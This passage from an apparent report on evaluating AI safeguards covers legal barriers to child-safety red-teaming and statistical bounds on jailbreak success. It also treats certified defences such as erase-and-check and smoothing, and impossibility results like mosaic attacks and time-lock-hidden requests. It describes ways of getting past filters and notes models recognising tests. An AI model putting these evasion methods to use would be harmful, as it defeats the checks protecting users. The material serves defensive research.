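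These substitutes give much weaker evidence than a direct test. A filter may block every request in the test set and still miss the coded language that offenders use. The output classifier is even harder to test, because someone has to check it against illegal images. Thorn's engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who are authorised to hold such material. One of the engineers told Mithani that Thorn would do more red-teaming if the legal risks were clearer.

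The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child abuse, published *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* in July 2026. It recommends that companies work with child-safety and legal experts to decide what they can test directly and what needs a substitute. Companies should also plan what to do if a lawful test unexpectedly produces an illegal image.

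In the US, companies must report such an image to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). The coalition has written a standard form for these reports that explains that the image came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim. Without that explanation, investigators could waste time looking for an offender.

The coalition also warns against ranking companies by the number of failures they report. Finding 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts means a much higher failure rate than finding 500 in 10 million, and a company may find more because its testing has improved. The coalition's members have an obvious interest in this argument, but it is right, because punishing high counts would reward companies that barely test. It would be better to publish the number of attempts and the methods alongside the failures, which the coalition encourages but can't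 compel.

#### Authorised testing in the UK

Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 contains a "technology testing defence", which creates a legal route to direct testing for those with a minister's permission. Ministers can allow relevant organisations to possess image generators adapted for child abuse, for purposes such as finding out what the generators can do, according to the government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (UK government, 2026). The government's announcement of the plan, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, extended the proposal to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

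The Act protects only the particular people whom ministers authorise, and ministers have to make regulations before they can authorise anyone. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, planned to help the Home Office work out the conditions with outside experts, including how to prevent leaks and protect the testers' wellbeing. Until a company has its authorisation, it should assume that the old prohibitions apply.

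The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a generator adapted for child abuse imagery, with a maximum sentence of five years. It targets offenders who modify models for this purpose, and the government says it won't criminalise AI developers. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) includes separate defences for preventing or investigating crime, for the intelligence agencies and for Ofcom's online safety work. The offence had not come into force as of August 2026.

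#### The missing protection in the US

The US had no federal protection for such testing when Mithani reviewed the law in September 2025. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its ban on possession, but a state exemption doesn't protect anyone from federal prosecution. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Mithani that red-teamers were working "with one hand tied behind their backs", while offenders didn't have that constraint.

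Pfefferkorn wants Congress to create a narrow safe harbour. The main objection is that offenders could pose as safety researchers. Protecting only a company's employees and contractors would reduce that risk, but it would also exclude most independent testers. The Justice Department could instead promise not to prosecute good-faith testing, as it did for computer security research in 2022. A promise would be quicker than a law, but a later administration could withdraw it. After the Grok episode, Pfefferkorn repeated the call and urged Congress to hold hearings immediately (Stanford HAI, *Riana Pfefferkorn*).

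PolicyRisk's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) summarises a Senate bill that Mark Warner introduced and Jon Husted has co-sponsored. The bill would bar federal agencies from buying or using AI that generates child abuse imagery or non-consensual intimate images. It would also give NIST 90 days to set benchmarks and 180 days to start a voluntary testing programme, and let victims sue for $50,000 or their actual losses.

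The summary lists no immunity for testers. If the bill passed in that form, people harmed because a developer lacked proper controls could sue the developer, but its staff could still face prosecution for running the most direct test of those controls.

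## What zero successful attacks shows, in numbers

Suppose a tester sends a model 1,000 attacks and all of them fail. The true success rate may still be above zero, since a kind of attack that works once in 5,000 tries will usually fail 1,000 times in a row. The tester can calculate an upper bound on the true rate only if the attacks were independent random draws from a stated population.

### The rule of three

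If each attack has probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that *n* independent attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The ceiling is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

When every attack in a test fails, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the true success rate at about 3 divided by the number of attacks. After 1,000 failed attacks, that limit is 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, a test of this size would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 0.3% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

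Some researchers use a stricter version of the rule of three. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a published attack failed to get either of two defended models to comply with any of 100 forbidden requests. The paper gives the upper limit as 3.6% instead of 3% because its interval splits the 5% chance of error between its two ends, which replaces the 3 in the rule with about 3.7.

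If the true success rate is at the 0.3% ceiling, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent tries, as many as the tester made, has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.997^1000). The test can't rule this out. To keep that attacker's chance below 1%, the true rate would have to be about 0.001% or less, and the tester would need around 300,000 failures in a row to show it.

Judging errors raise the upper bound on the success rate further. If the judge detects only three-quarters of real successes, 1,000 recorded failures are consistent with a true success rate as high as 0.4%.

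### A thousand draws from 100 million

FAR.AI's leaderboard study tried 1,000 random combinations of jailbreak building blocks, out of more than 100 million, and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the combinations, or 300,000 out of 100 million, could still be universal jailbreaks.

This calculation assumes random sampling, which is roughly what Timm and colleagues did. Many combinations share building blocks, but this doesn't affect the calculation, because random draws are independent even when the population contains many near-copies. The researchers departed from simple random sampling by spreading the draws evenly over the 23 core strategies. Each strategy therefore had only about 43 draws, so up to 7% of the combinations built on any single strategy could work. If some strategies allow many more combinations than others,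 the 0.3% applies to another draw made by the same procedure rather than to all combinations, so the 300,000 is only a rough figure.

The judge is a bigger problem. When people checked 600 answers, they found it had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. A combination had to succeed on 75% of requests to count as universal. At that miss rate, one that truly worked on 90% would score about 69% on average and usually fall short. The judge probably misses fewer successes from the strongest jailbreaks, since hundreds of combinations passed on Grok 4.5. But the human check included no successful attacks on the Claude or GPT models, so it can't show how often the judge would miss one on those models.

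Timm and colleagues first tested Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning level. Models are generally easier to jailbreak at that level than at a high one, which makes the result of zero successful attacks stronger.

The ceiling also applies only to universal jailbreaks. A combination that worked on a third of requests would have counted as a failed attack, but it could be enough for an attacker with a single goal. The rule doesn't apply to the study's other 500 combinations, because an expert chose them.

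### Deriving a minimum cost

FAR.AI also used the rule of three to estimate what an attacker would have to spend on these two models. Its formula is roughly:

cost = price per request × requests per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy

The imagined attacker tests each candidate jailbreak on 8 requests and drops it unless at least 4 succeed. Those that pass get a full test of 103 requests. That many are needed to distinguish an 85% success rate from a 75% one, with a 5% chance of accepting a jailbreak that succeeds 75% of the time and an 80% chance of accepting one that succeeds 85% of the time. The redundancy factor increases the number of requests the attacker needs when the working jailbreaks are near-duplicates.

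The average number of candidates an attacker has to try is the number in the pool divided by the number that work. If none work, the cost is infinite, so Timm and colleagues replace the zero with 3, the upper limit on working jailbreaks per 1,000 under the rule of three. The average is then 1,000/3, or about 333 candidates. The published minimum cost is $14,200.

That minimum is an average. Even if each candidate has only a 0.3% chance of working, about one attacker in ten will find a jailbreak within the first 35, at around a tenth of the average cost.

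The figure may also be too high. FAR.AI gives the same $14,200 for an attacker who skips the first screen and runs the full test on every candidate. By its own formula, screening should make the search up to 13 times cheaper when nearly every candidate fails immediately. The published figure matches 333 full tests at about 41 cents a request. If FAR.AI calculated it that way, an attacker who screened first would pay about $1,100 on average. That is still more than the estimates of $102 to $581 for the domains in which Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed, but the gap is much smaller than the published one.

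### Why related prompts count for less

Because results for different wordings of a request tend to be correlated, 50 goals in 20 wordings each are weaker evidence than 1,000 separate goals. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Here *m* is the number of prompts per goal and *r* is the correlation between the results for two wordings of the same goal. The effective sample size, which is used in the rule of three, is the total number of prompts divided by the design effect.

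| Correlation | Design effect | Effective sample | Ceiling on the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 345 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 95 | about 3% |
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 6% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the ceiling is ten times as high as the raw count suggests. Even a correlation of 0.1 triples it.

Testers can't calculate the correlation when no attack succeeds, because the outcomes don't vary. They have to use a value from an earlier test in which some attacks worked, and a high value is safer. The correction is also approximate in this case, so the 3% is a reasonable working figure rather than an exact limit.

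### How success grows with repeated attempts

A single-try success rate doesn't show how quickly successes build up over repeated tries, because that depends on how much the chance of success varies between requests.

Zhang and colleagues tested two defences on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. One, which has the model assess each request before answering, stopped 99.8% of single tries. The other, a separate classifier, stopped 95.6%. But over 100 tries at each of 100 forbidden requests, the first defence let 12 requests through at least once, and the classifier let through 10. If all requests had been equally likely to get through on each try, the numbers would have been about 18 and 99. The likely reason is that the model's assessment varies between tries and may eventually be lenient, whereas the classifier's mistakes fall on the same few requests every time.

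Repeated tries can also be less informative than they look. Zhang and colleagues found they had sent one model the same prompt 100 times with its randomness turned off, so the 100 tries amounted to one. They turned the randomness up and reran the experiments. They now recommend counting how many of the answers differ, although a filter that always blocks with the same message will give identical answers even when it is working properly. If 1,000 tries are all copies of one failed attack, they count as a single failure, which leaves an upper limit of 95% on the attack's success rate.

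In 2024, John Hughes and colleagues introduced Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends many slightly altered versions of a request and needs only one to work. They found that success rose with the number of tries along a regular curve. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive a similar curve by assuming that the chances of success for different requests follow a beta distribution, a standard way to describe how probabilities vary. If testers know the success rate after *n* tries, they can estimate it for a larger number, *N*:

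success after *N* tries ≈ 1 − (1 − success after *n* tries) × (*n*/*N*)^α

The exponent α is small when many requests have a near-zero chance of succeeding on any one try, and the share of requests that have succeeded then rises slowly with more tries. If 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 tries each and α is 0.3, about 80% will have succeeded after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, using three kinds of attack on two models. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true rate, was off by 12.04 points. It assumes that a request that has failed 100 times will never succeed, and people tend to misread zero successful attacks in the same way. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the simpler method predicted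 a success rate of 77% and Feng's predicted 89%. The true rate was 93%.

The best attack can also change with the number of tries. On GPT-4.1-mini, one method did worse than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A tester who tries each attack only once may therefore choose the wrong one for a longer test.

Feng's method needs at least a few successes. If every try at every request fails, the best fit is a success rate of zero, and the method predicts that no attack will ever work.

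### Forecasting failures that no one has seen

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get around this by measuring how close each prompt came to producing a harmful answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so a developer can calculate how likely a prompt was to produce a particular harmful answer even if the model never gave it. Jones and colleagues call this the prompt's elicitation probability.

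The forecasts depend on the most dangerous prompts. The method takes the ten highest elicitation probabilities (*p*) in a small test and fits a straight line relating −log(−log *p*) to the logarithm of the number of prompts, then extends the line to a larger number of prompts.

For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. A tester who sent each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no successful attacks, but someone who found the worst prompt in 100,000 could expect it to work within about 60 tries.

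Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolates from the average prompt.

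A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. But developers can use this method to learn that a failure is likely before it happens, whereas the rule of three gives them only an upper limit on the failure rate.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, but a model could give the same help in many other words. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would succeed on more than half of tries.

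The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues say they didn't study attackers who adapt to the model, or users whose requests change over time. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test, while a popular chatbot answers billions of prompts.

### Counting the attacker's compute

In a count of attempts, a quick rewrite and an hour of computation each count as one. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that many studies run each attack with its original search settings, so one attack may have had a much larger budget than another. The paper compares attacks at an equal number of calls to the target.

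In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) instead count the arithmetic operations performed by the target, the judge and any attacker model, and plot the attack success rate against the total. Their main measure is the average compute per request that an attacker needs to reach a 50% success rate. They tested ten small open-weight models with three kinds of attack, each limited to ten steps.

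Their results show that the compute needed to break a larger model depends heavily on the attack. A gradient-based attack needed 20 times as much compute on a Qwen2.5 model about 15 times larger than the smallest one. A low-compute attack using ready-made templates needed only 2.8 times as much and still succeeded on 94% of requests. The compute needed also varied by type of request within a model. On a version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training, reaching a 50% success rate took about five times as much compute for harassment as for cybercrime.

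As a side effect, the extra safety training let the gradient-based attack reach a 50% success rate on Qwen3 4B, which it never did on the original model. The paper records the effort needed to reach 50% on the original as infinite, but this means only that ten steps weren't enough, and 36% of the attacks had succeeded by then.

Compute is useful for comparing automated attacks, but it leaves out an attacker's time, skill and risk of losing an account. A 50% threshold is also poorly suited to rare catastrophic harms, where even one answer that helps the attacker may be unacceptable. Ehghaghi and colleagues add that they did not test attacks designed for a particular defence, which would probably have made the models look weaker.

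### Why no such bound covers a determined attacker

All of these estimates assume that attackers draw prompts at random, as the test does, but a determined attacker chooses them deliberately. FAR.AI's expert did far better on Grok 4.5 than random search did. If 300,000 combinations worked on another model and most of them shared two building blocks, someone who guessed those two would quickly find a working combination. The 0.3% ceiling would still be correct, but it would not show how easily that attacker could succeed.

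For the same reason, a tester can't apply the rule of three to a human red team's log of 1,000 failed prompts. People write each prompt in response to the last refusal, so the prompts aren't independent and aren't a sample from any population the tester could describe.

No sample can include attacks that nobody has invented. FAR.AI made its combinations from known building blocks. Adding one new optional block would roughly double the number of combinations, and the original sample would contain none of the new ones.

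A result also applies only to the model and settings tested. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release on November 17, 2026. The tests included requests for help evading screening, which earlier OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused even with the separate biology filters switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version of the new model, tested the same way, rarely refused these requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

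Every version refused throughout the assessment when the full production safeguards were on. A team that had tested only that setup would have reported no successful attacks and missed that one of the layers was barely working. GPT-6 Astra's refusals also would not have been reliable evidence about its successor.

Finally, the model may behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. In September, OpenAI had already added a warning to the GPT-6 Astra system card that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings. It advised readers to consider the results alongside its findings on test recognition.

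Those tests mostly look for misbehaviour by the model itself, and it is less clear how much recognition affects refusals of harmful requests. A model that recognises a test might refuse more often, or it might comply because it takes the request to be harmless practice. Only the extra refusals would make a clean result misleading. If a model recognised 90% of test prompts and refused all of those for that reason, only 100 of 1,000 failed attacks would be evidence about ordinary use, and the ceiling would rise from 0.3% to 3%. If it recognised every prompt and refused for that reason, the test would set no ceiling.

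## Formal guarantees and impossibility results

A proof that a refusal is robust must show that the system refuses every prompt in a defined set. It can cover far more prompts than anyone could test, but its value depends on how the set is defined.

If a system always gives the same answer to the same prompt, running a list of 1,000 prompts proves how it responds to each of them. But developers want to cover every prompt that asks for help with a nerve agent, in any wording, and nobody has a mathematical definition of that set. Researchers have proved results about sets they can define, such as a known request with up to 20 extra tokens. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) points out that even the set of versions made by swapping in synonyms is too large to check one by one. If each of 20 words in a request could be any of five synonyms, there would be about 95 trillion versions.

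### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, introduced a defence against attacks that add text to a harmful request, as GCG does. Their procedure, erase-and-check, has four steps when the added text comes at the end:

1. Choose *d*, the largest number of added tokens to defend against.
2. Run a filter on the whole prompt.
3. Delete the last token and run the filter on the rest. Repeat with the last two tokens deleted, then three, up to *d*.
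4. Refuse if the filter flags any of these versions.

To prove this, let *P* be the harmful request and *A* the text appended to it, which has at most *d* tokens. At some point the procedure deletes exactly as many tokens as *A* contains, which leaves *P*. If the filter flags *P* on its own, the procedure refuses *P* + *A*. This holds whatever *A* contains, including endings nobody has thought of yet.

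A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 20-token endings, and the procedure covers them all in 21 checks. The number of checks rises steeply if the attacker can add text elsewhere. The table assumes 20 tokens added to a 16-token request, which is about the average length in Kumar's test set.

| Where the attacker adds text | What the procedure deletes | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | Endings of up to 20 tokens | 21 |
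| In one block anywhere | Every block of up to 20 tokens | 531 |
| Scattered through the request | Every combination of up to 20 tokens | About 55 billion |

For scattered tokens, Kumar and colleagues went no further than six deletions, which took 28 seconds per prompt even with a small, fast filter.

The guaranteed detection rate equals the filter's detection rate on the original requests. It was 92% when Llama 2 acted as the filter and 100% for a small classifier trained for the job, which the researchers tested on 120 requests. Both versions accepted at least 97% of harmless prompts in the tests with added endings, but these prompts were easy, such as a request to explain supply and demand.

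The guarantee therefore does not cover requests that the filter misses. With Llama Guard 3 as the filter, for example, the guaranteed detection rate would be 94% for Karne's blunt requests but only 15% for the indirect ones.

The proof doesn't cover paraphrases because deleting words from a paraphrase can't recover the original wording. For example, no deletion from "What can a person do about a shut door without a key?" produces "How do I pick a lock?", so the filter never checks the wording it is known to flag. Kumar and colleagues left changes to the request itself for future work.

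The procedure also makes some over-refusal unavoidable. Suppose a moderator pastes in a threatening message and asks whether it breaks the rules. The question adds only a few tokens to the harmful text, so if the filter flags the message alone, the procedure has to refuse the moderator's request too.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing makes many randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses to them. SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes random characters in each copy, runs the model on all the copies and takes a majority vote on whether the attack worked. It returns one of the answers that agrees with the majority. The method relies on the fact that a few typos usually stop an attack made of nonsense characters from working.

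*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out the formal guarantee. If each of *N* copies independently resists the attack with probability *a*, the chance that at least half of them resist is:

Σ C(*N*, *t*) × *a*^*t* × (1 − *a*)^(*N* − *t*), summed from *t* = *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*

Voting helps only if most copies would resist the attack anyway. With ten copies, the defence holds 99.4% of the time if each copy has an 80% chance of resisting, but only 37% of the time if that chance is 40%.

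The original proof put a lower limit on *a* by assuming that an attack always fails once at least *k* characters of the added text have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that this assumption rarely holds. On two small models, the success rate fell gradually as more characters changed, and the curves they fitted levelled off above zero. They assume instead that an attack with *k* or more changes succeeds with probability at most ε. In their worked example, a company accepts an ε of 5%, which corresponds to six changed characters in their measurements of GCG on Llama 2. Ten copies are then enough to stop the attack at least 95% of the time.

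This is a much weaker guarantee than a proof about every possible ending. The 5% comes from attacks the researchers measured, and a new attack might survive typos better, as PAIR, which writes ordinary sentences, already does. An attacker can also resend the same prompt to get a new set of random copies. If the defence holds 95% of the time, an attacker has a better than even chance of getting through within 14 tries.

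Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, apply smoothing to a safety detector, which lets them avoid assuming that attacks are fragile. In one version, the detector reads many copies of a prompt, with each token hidden with probability *b*. Suppose its average score for a harmful request is *s*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and an attacker then replaces *d* tokens. All the replaced tokens are hidden in a share *b*^*d* of the copies, so those copies look just as they did before the attack. Even if the detector scores every other copy as zero, its average is at least:

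*s* − (1 − *b*^*d*)

If the score *s* is 0.95 and half the tokens are hidden, replacing two tokens could lower the score to as low as 0.2. Hiding 90% of the tokens raises that minimum to 0.76, but the detector then has to recognise a harmful request from a tenth of its text.

Chen and colleagues used a related method, which swaps tokens at random, to guarantee detection against an average of 2.02 replaced tokens for a detector based on GPT-4o. For one based on Llama 3 8B, the average was 6.41 when the attacker could change only a reserved area at the end of the prompt. The GPT-4o guarantee, unlike that of erase-and-check, covers changes to the request itself, but replacing two tokens is seldom enough to paraphrase it. The researchers also proved that no method can guarantee more without using more information about how the detector works than its average score on the original prompt.

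### Certificates over meaning

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, call their method "Certified Semantic Smoothing", but its guarantee is still measured in changed tokens and doesn't extend to every paraphrase. In tests, the method cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%.

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) come closer to a guarantee about meaning by working with a filter's internal activity instead of the text it reads. A filter turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, then calculates a score from their weighted sum. They recorded these numbers for 10,000 toxic texts and drew a box around them. The lowest score in the box is at one corner, which they find by taking the smallest value of each number with a positive weight and the largest value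 of each number with a negative weight. If that corner scores above the threshold, every point in the box does too.

All the boxes failed for all three filters tested. Some of the toxic texts scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds, so any box that contained them had to fail.

Kezins and colleagues then replaced the boxes with bell-shaped clouds of probability and calculated how much of each cloud the filter would flag. The share was 90% for a filter based on GPT-2, 80% for one based on Llama 3.1 8B and 55% for one based on BERT, an older language model. Lowering the threshold raised BERT's share to 100%, but the filter then also flagged 59 of 100 harmless texts. The clouds were fitted to known examples of toxicity, so a paraphrase could fall outside them. The proof also covers only the last step of the filter's calculation.

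Such a proof is also harder because rewording alone can change a filter's score. In some tests by Pinneri and Louizos, the score changed by more than 0.94 out of 1.

Another approach is to list the rewordings in advance. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) uses one list of edits that keep a text's meaning and another of edits that change it. A program checks whether every edit on the first list moves the text's numerical representation less than any edit on the second. The check is exact, but people have to write the lists, and the result doesn't apply to edits they left out.

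Some guarantees concern the model's answers instead. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to limit the probability that an attacker can make a model answer outside its intended subject. This suits a customer-service bot but not a general chatbot, which has no narrow subject to keep to.

Other recent guarantees have a narrower scope or a weaker form:

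- **One prompt:** *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) limits the probability of a harmful answer to a single fixed prompt.
- **Average risk:** *C-SafeGen* (2026) calculates a limit on a system's risk that holds with high probability. It uses conformal methods, which generally assume that future prompts resemble the sample.
- **Conversations:** If a system has a guaranteed 99% chance of staying safe in each turn, multiplying gives only about 60% over 50 turns. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) gets a better figure by grouping similar stages of a conversation and limiting the risk of moving between them.

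### A rare behaviour that a prompt can bring back

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that making a bad behaviour rare doesn't put it out of an attacker's reach. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text:

model = α × bad component + (1 − α) × good component

Text that is typical of the bad component shifts the model towards it, much as evidence shifts the odds in favour of a hypothesis. Each such sentence multiplies the odds by roughly *e*^β, where β measures how different the two components are. The length of prompt that is enough to bring out the bad behaviour is:

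sentences = (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β

Here ε is how closely the model has to match the bad component. If α is one in 66 million, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, five sentences are enough, and making the behaviour another million times rarer adds fewer than three. These values of α and β are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models.

The theorem requires the bad component to stay bad after any prompt and to remain distinguishable from the good one however long the text gets. A non-zero probability of bad behaviour isn't enough, because a model whose harmful answers are only scattered lapses may have no such component. In an experiment on Llama 2 13B, with a retrained copy standing in for the bad component, a prompt of about three sentences was enough to bring out the bad behaviour. But the experiment tested traits such as agreeableness, so it doesn't show that a model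 would give accurate instructions for a weapon.

The proof also concerns the model without its filters. An input filter might well recognise the attack text constructed in the proof, because that text is a sample of the bad behaviour.

### A forbidden whole from permitted parts

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that filters also have limits. They describe a mosaic attack, in which a user asks for several harmless components in separate conversations and then combines them. For example, each function in a piece of malware may have an ordinary use. A filter that checks one conversation at a time can't detect what the user plans to build.

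The user has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. Glukhov and colleagues concede that a model gives no help by supplying the letters of the alphabet to someone who already knows what to spell. The attack is most useful when the parts are hard to make but easy to assemble.

They also describe an extreme case in which a filter allows only two replies. A user could have the model treat them as 0 and 1 and spell out a forbidden answer one bit at a time. A 3,000-character answer, at eight bits per character, would take 24,000 requests.

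They also prove that if the user may know a secret code, a filter that has to block every disguised version of a forbidden answer must block everything or nothing. This is because any harmless-looking answer could be a forbidden one in disguise. The proof assumes that the model can apply any code reliably and that the filter receives only the answer, so it doesn't apply to a filter that also receives the request.

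They also cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will behave in a forbidden way. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is finite. Even in theory, it rules out only a filter that sorts every program correctly. A filter could still stop every harmful program by blocking all the programs it can't verify, but it would also block many harmless ones.

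### Requests hidden from a weaker filter

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to hide a harmful request from any filter that runs much faster than the model. They rely on a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The solver starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n*:

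solution = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

As far as anyone knows, the solver has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help. But the attacker has a shortcut, because they chose the two primes whose product is *n*. If *t* is a billion, the solver needs a billion steps, while the attacker needs only a few thousand for an *n* of typical size.

The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the solution to a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the prompt filter does not. A program that writes innocent prompts makes random choices between words, and the attacker replaces those choices with the encrypted request, which also looks random. The result reads like any other innocent prompt. A specially built model can recover the encrypted request from the word choices, solve the puzzle to decrypt it, and obey it.

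Ball and colleagues prove that such a model can exist. They admit that its behaviour is contrived, but argue that contrived flaws have mattered before, such as the one behind a theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. The proof also assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, that there are many possible innocent prompts, and that the filter can't inspect the model's internals. The model gives its harmful answer in plain text, so an output filter could still catch it.

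A separate theorem covers output filters, including those that run longer than the model. In that theorem, the harm is hidden in a puzzle that would take far too long to solve, so a user who wanted weapon instructions couldn't read them either. The theorem is more relevant to answers whose harm appears only when someone acts on them, such as a business plan that excludes certain customers without saying so.

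### Costs, accounts and limits on attempts

The usual reply to all three arguments is that a worst-case proof doesn't show how hard an attack would be to carry out, and that real products also have accounts, monitoring and limits on attempts.

The reply works well against the 24,000-request attack, which a daily limit would slow greatly. It is weaker against a mosaic of five or six parts, because a user can spread the requests over several accounts or several companies' models. Glukhov and colleagues recommend access controls and monitoring, but as ways to manage the risk rather than remove it. Monitoring can also be too slow. One company suspended GAO's account only after the tests had ended.

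The reply to Wolf's argument is only partly right. The formula does cap how long the prompt has to be, and that cap is low. It leaves out the effort of finding the prompt, which limits on attempts can increase, at least until someone shares a prompt that works.

Ball's construction takes the attacker little computation, but somebody first has to build a model that decodes hidden requests. It is therefore weak evidence of how easily people can jailbreak today's chatbots, but a stronger argument against relying on a filter that uses little computation to control an untrusted model.

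None of these account-based defences helps once people can download a model's weights and run it themselves.

The impossibility arguments rule out a general method that perfectly separates harmful from harmless for every possible model by inspecting only prompts or only answers, but they don't contradict the narrower guarantees. If erase-and-check's filter flags a request, the method still flags it after any short addition, partly because the method allows some harmless requests to be refused. A complete guarantee is possible in principle if a system accepts only pre-approved prompts and gives only pre-approved answers. Glukhov and colleagues describe such a system as a large lookup table, and say that checking every combination could still be impractical.

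## From test results to a release decision

A red team gives the developer a record of what it tried and what worked, and the developer has to decide whether to release the model. A few successful attacks may be tolerable if they give attackers little help, but if a single missed attack could cause a catastrophe, even a test that finds no successful attacks may not be enough to justify release.

Developers can make this reasoning explicit in a safety case. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two ways to argue that the risk of misuse is low. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model couldn't help an attacker much even without safeguards, so jailbreaks hardly matter. Once a model has dangerous capabilities, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards will keep attackers from using them, and this argument depends on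 red-teaming.

### The UK institute's five steps

In February 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published a procedure for building the argument from safeguards. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep attackers out and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time.
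3. Gather evidence that they work, for example from red-teaming, fixed tests and automated attacks. Outsiders should collect some of this evidence or review it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and write down why.

The first step is to turn a rule for users into a requirement for the developer. A red team can't test a policy that forbids users to carry out cyberattacks, but it can test whether the developer has met a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from getting help with them.

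The five-step procedure has no pass mark, so two developers could follow it with identical evidence and reach opposite decisions. UK AISI took up this problem in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, asking what developers should measure and what thresholds they should set for a given level of risk. The procedure also leaves out protection against theft of the model's weights.

### The harm and the attacker

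The institute worked with outside researchers on *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). The paper gives a detailed example in which an imaginary developer has a chatbot that could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer has to show that releasing the chatbot with safeguards would add no more than a set amount of expected harm, measured for example in deaths per year.

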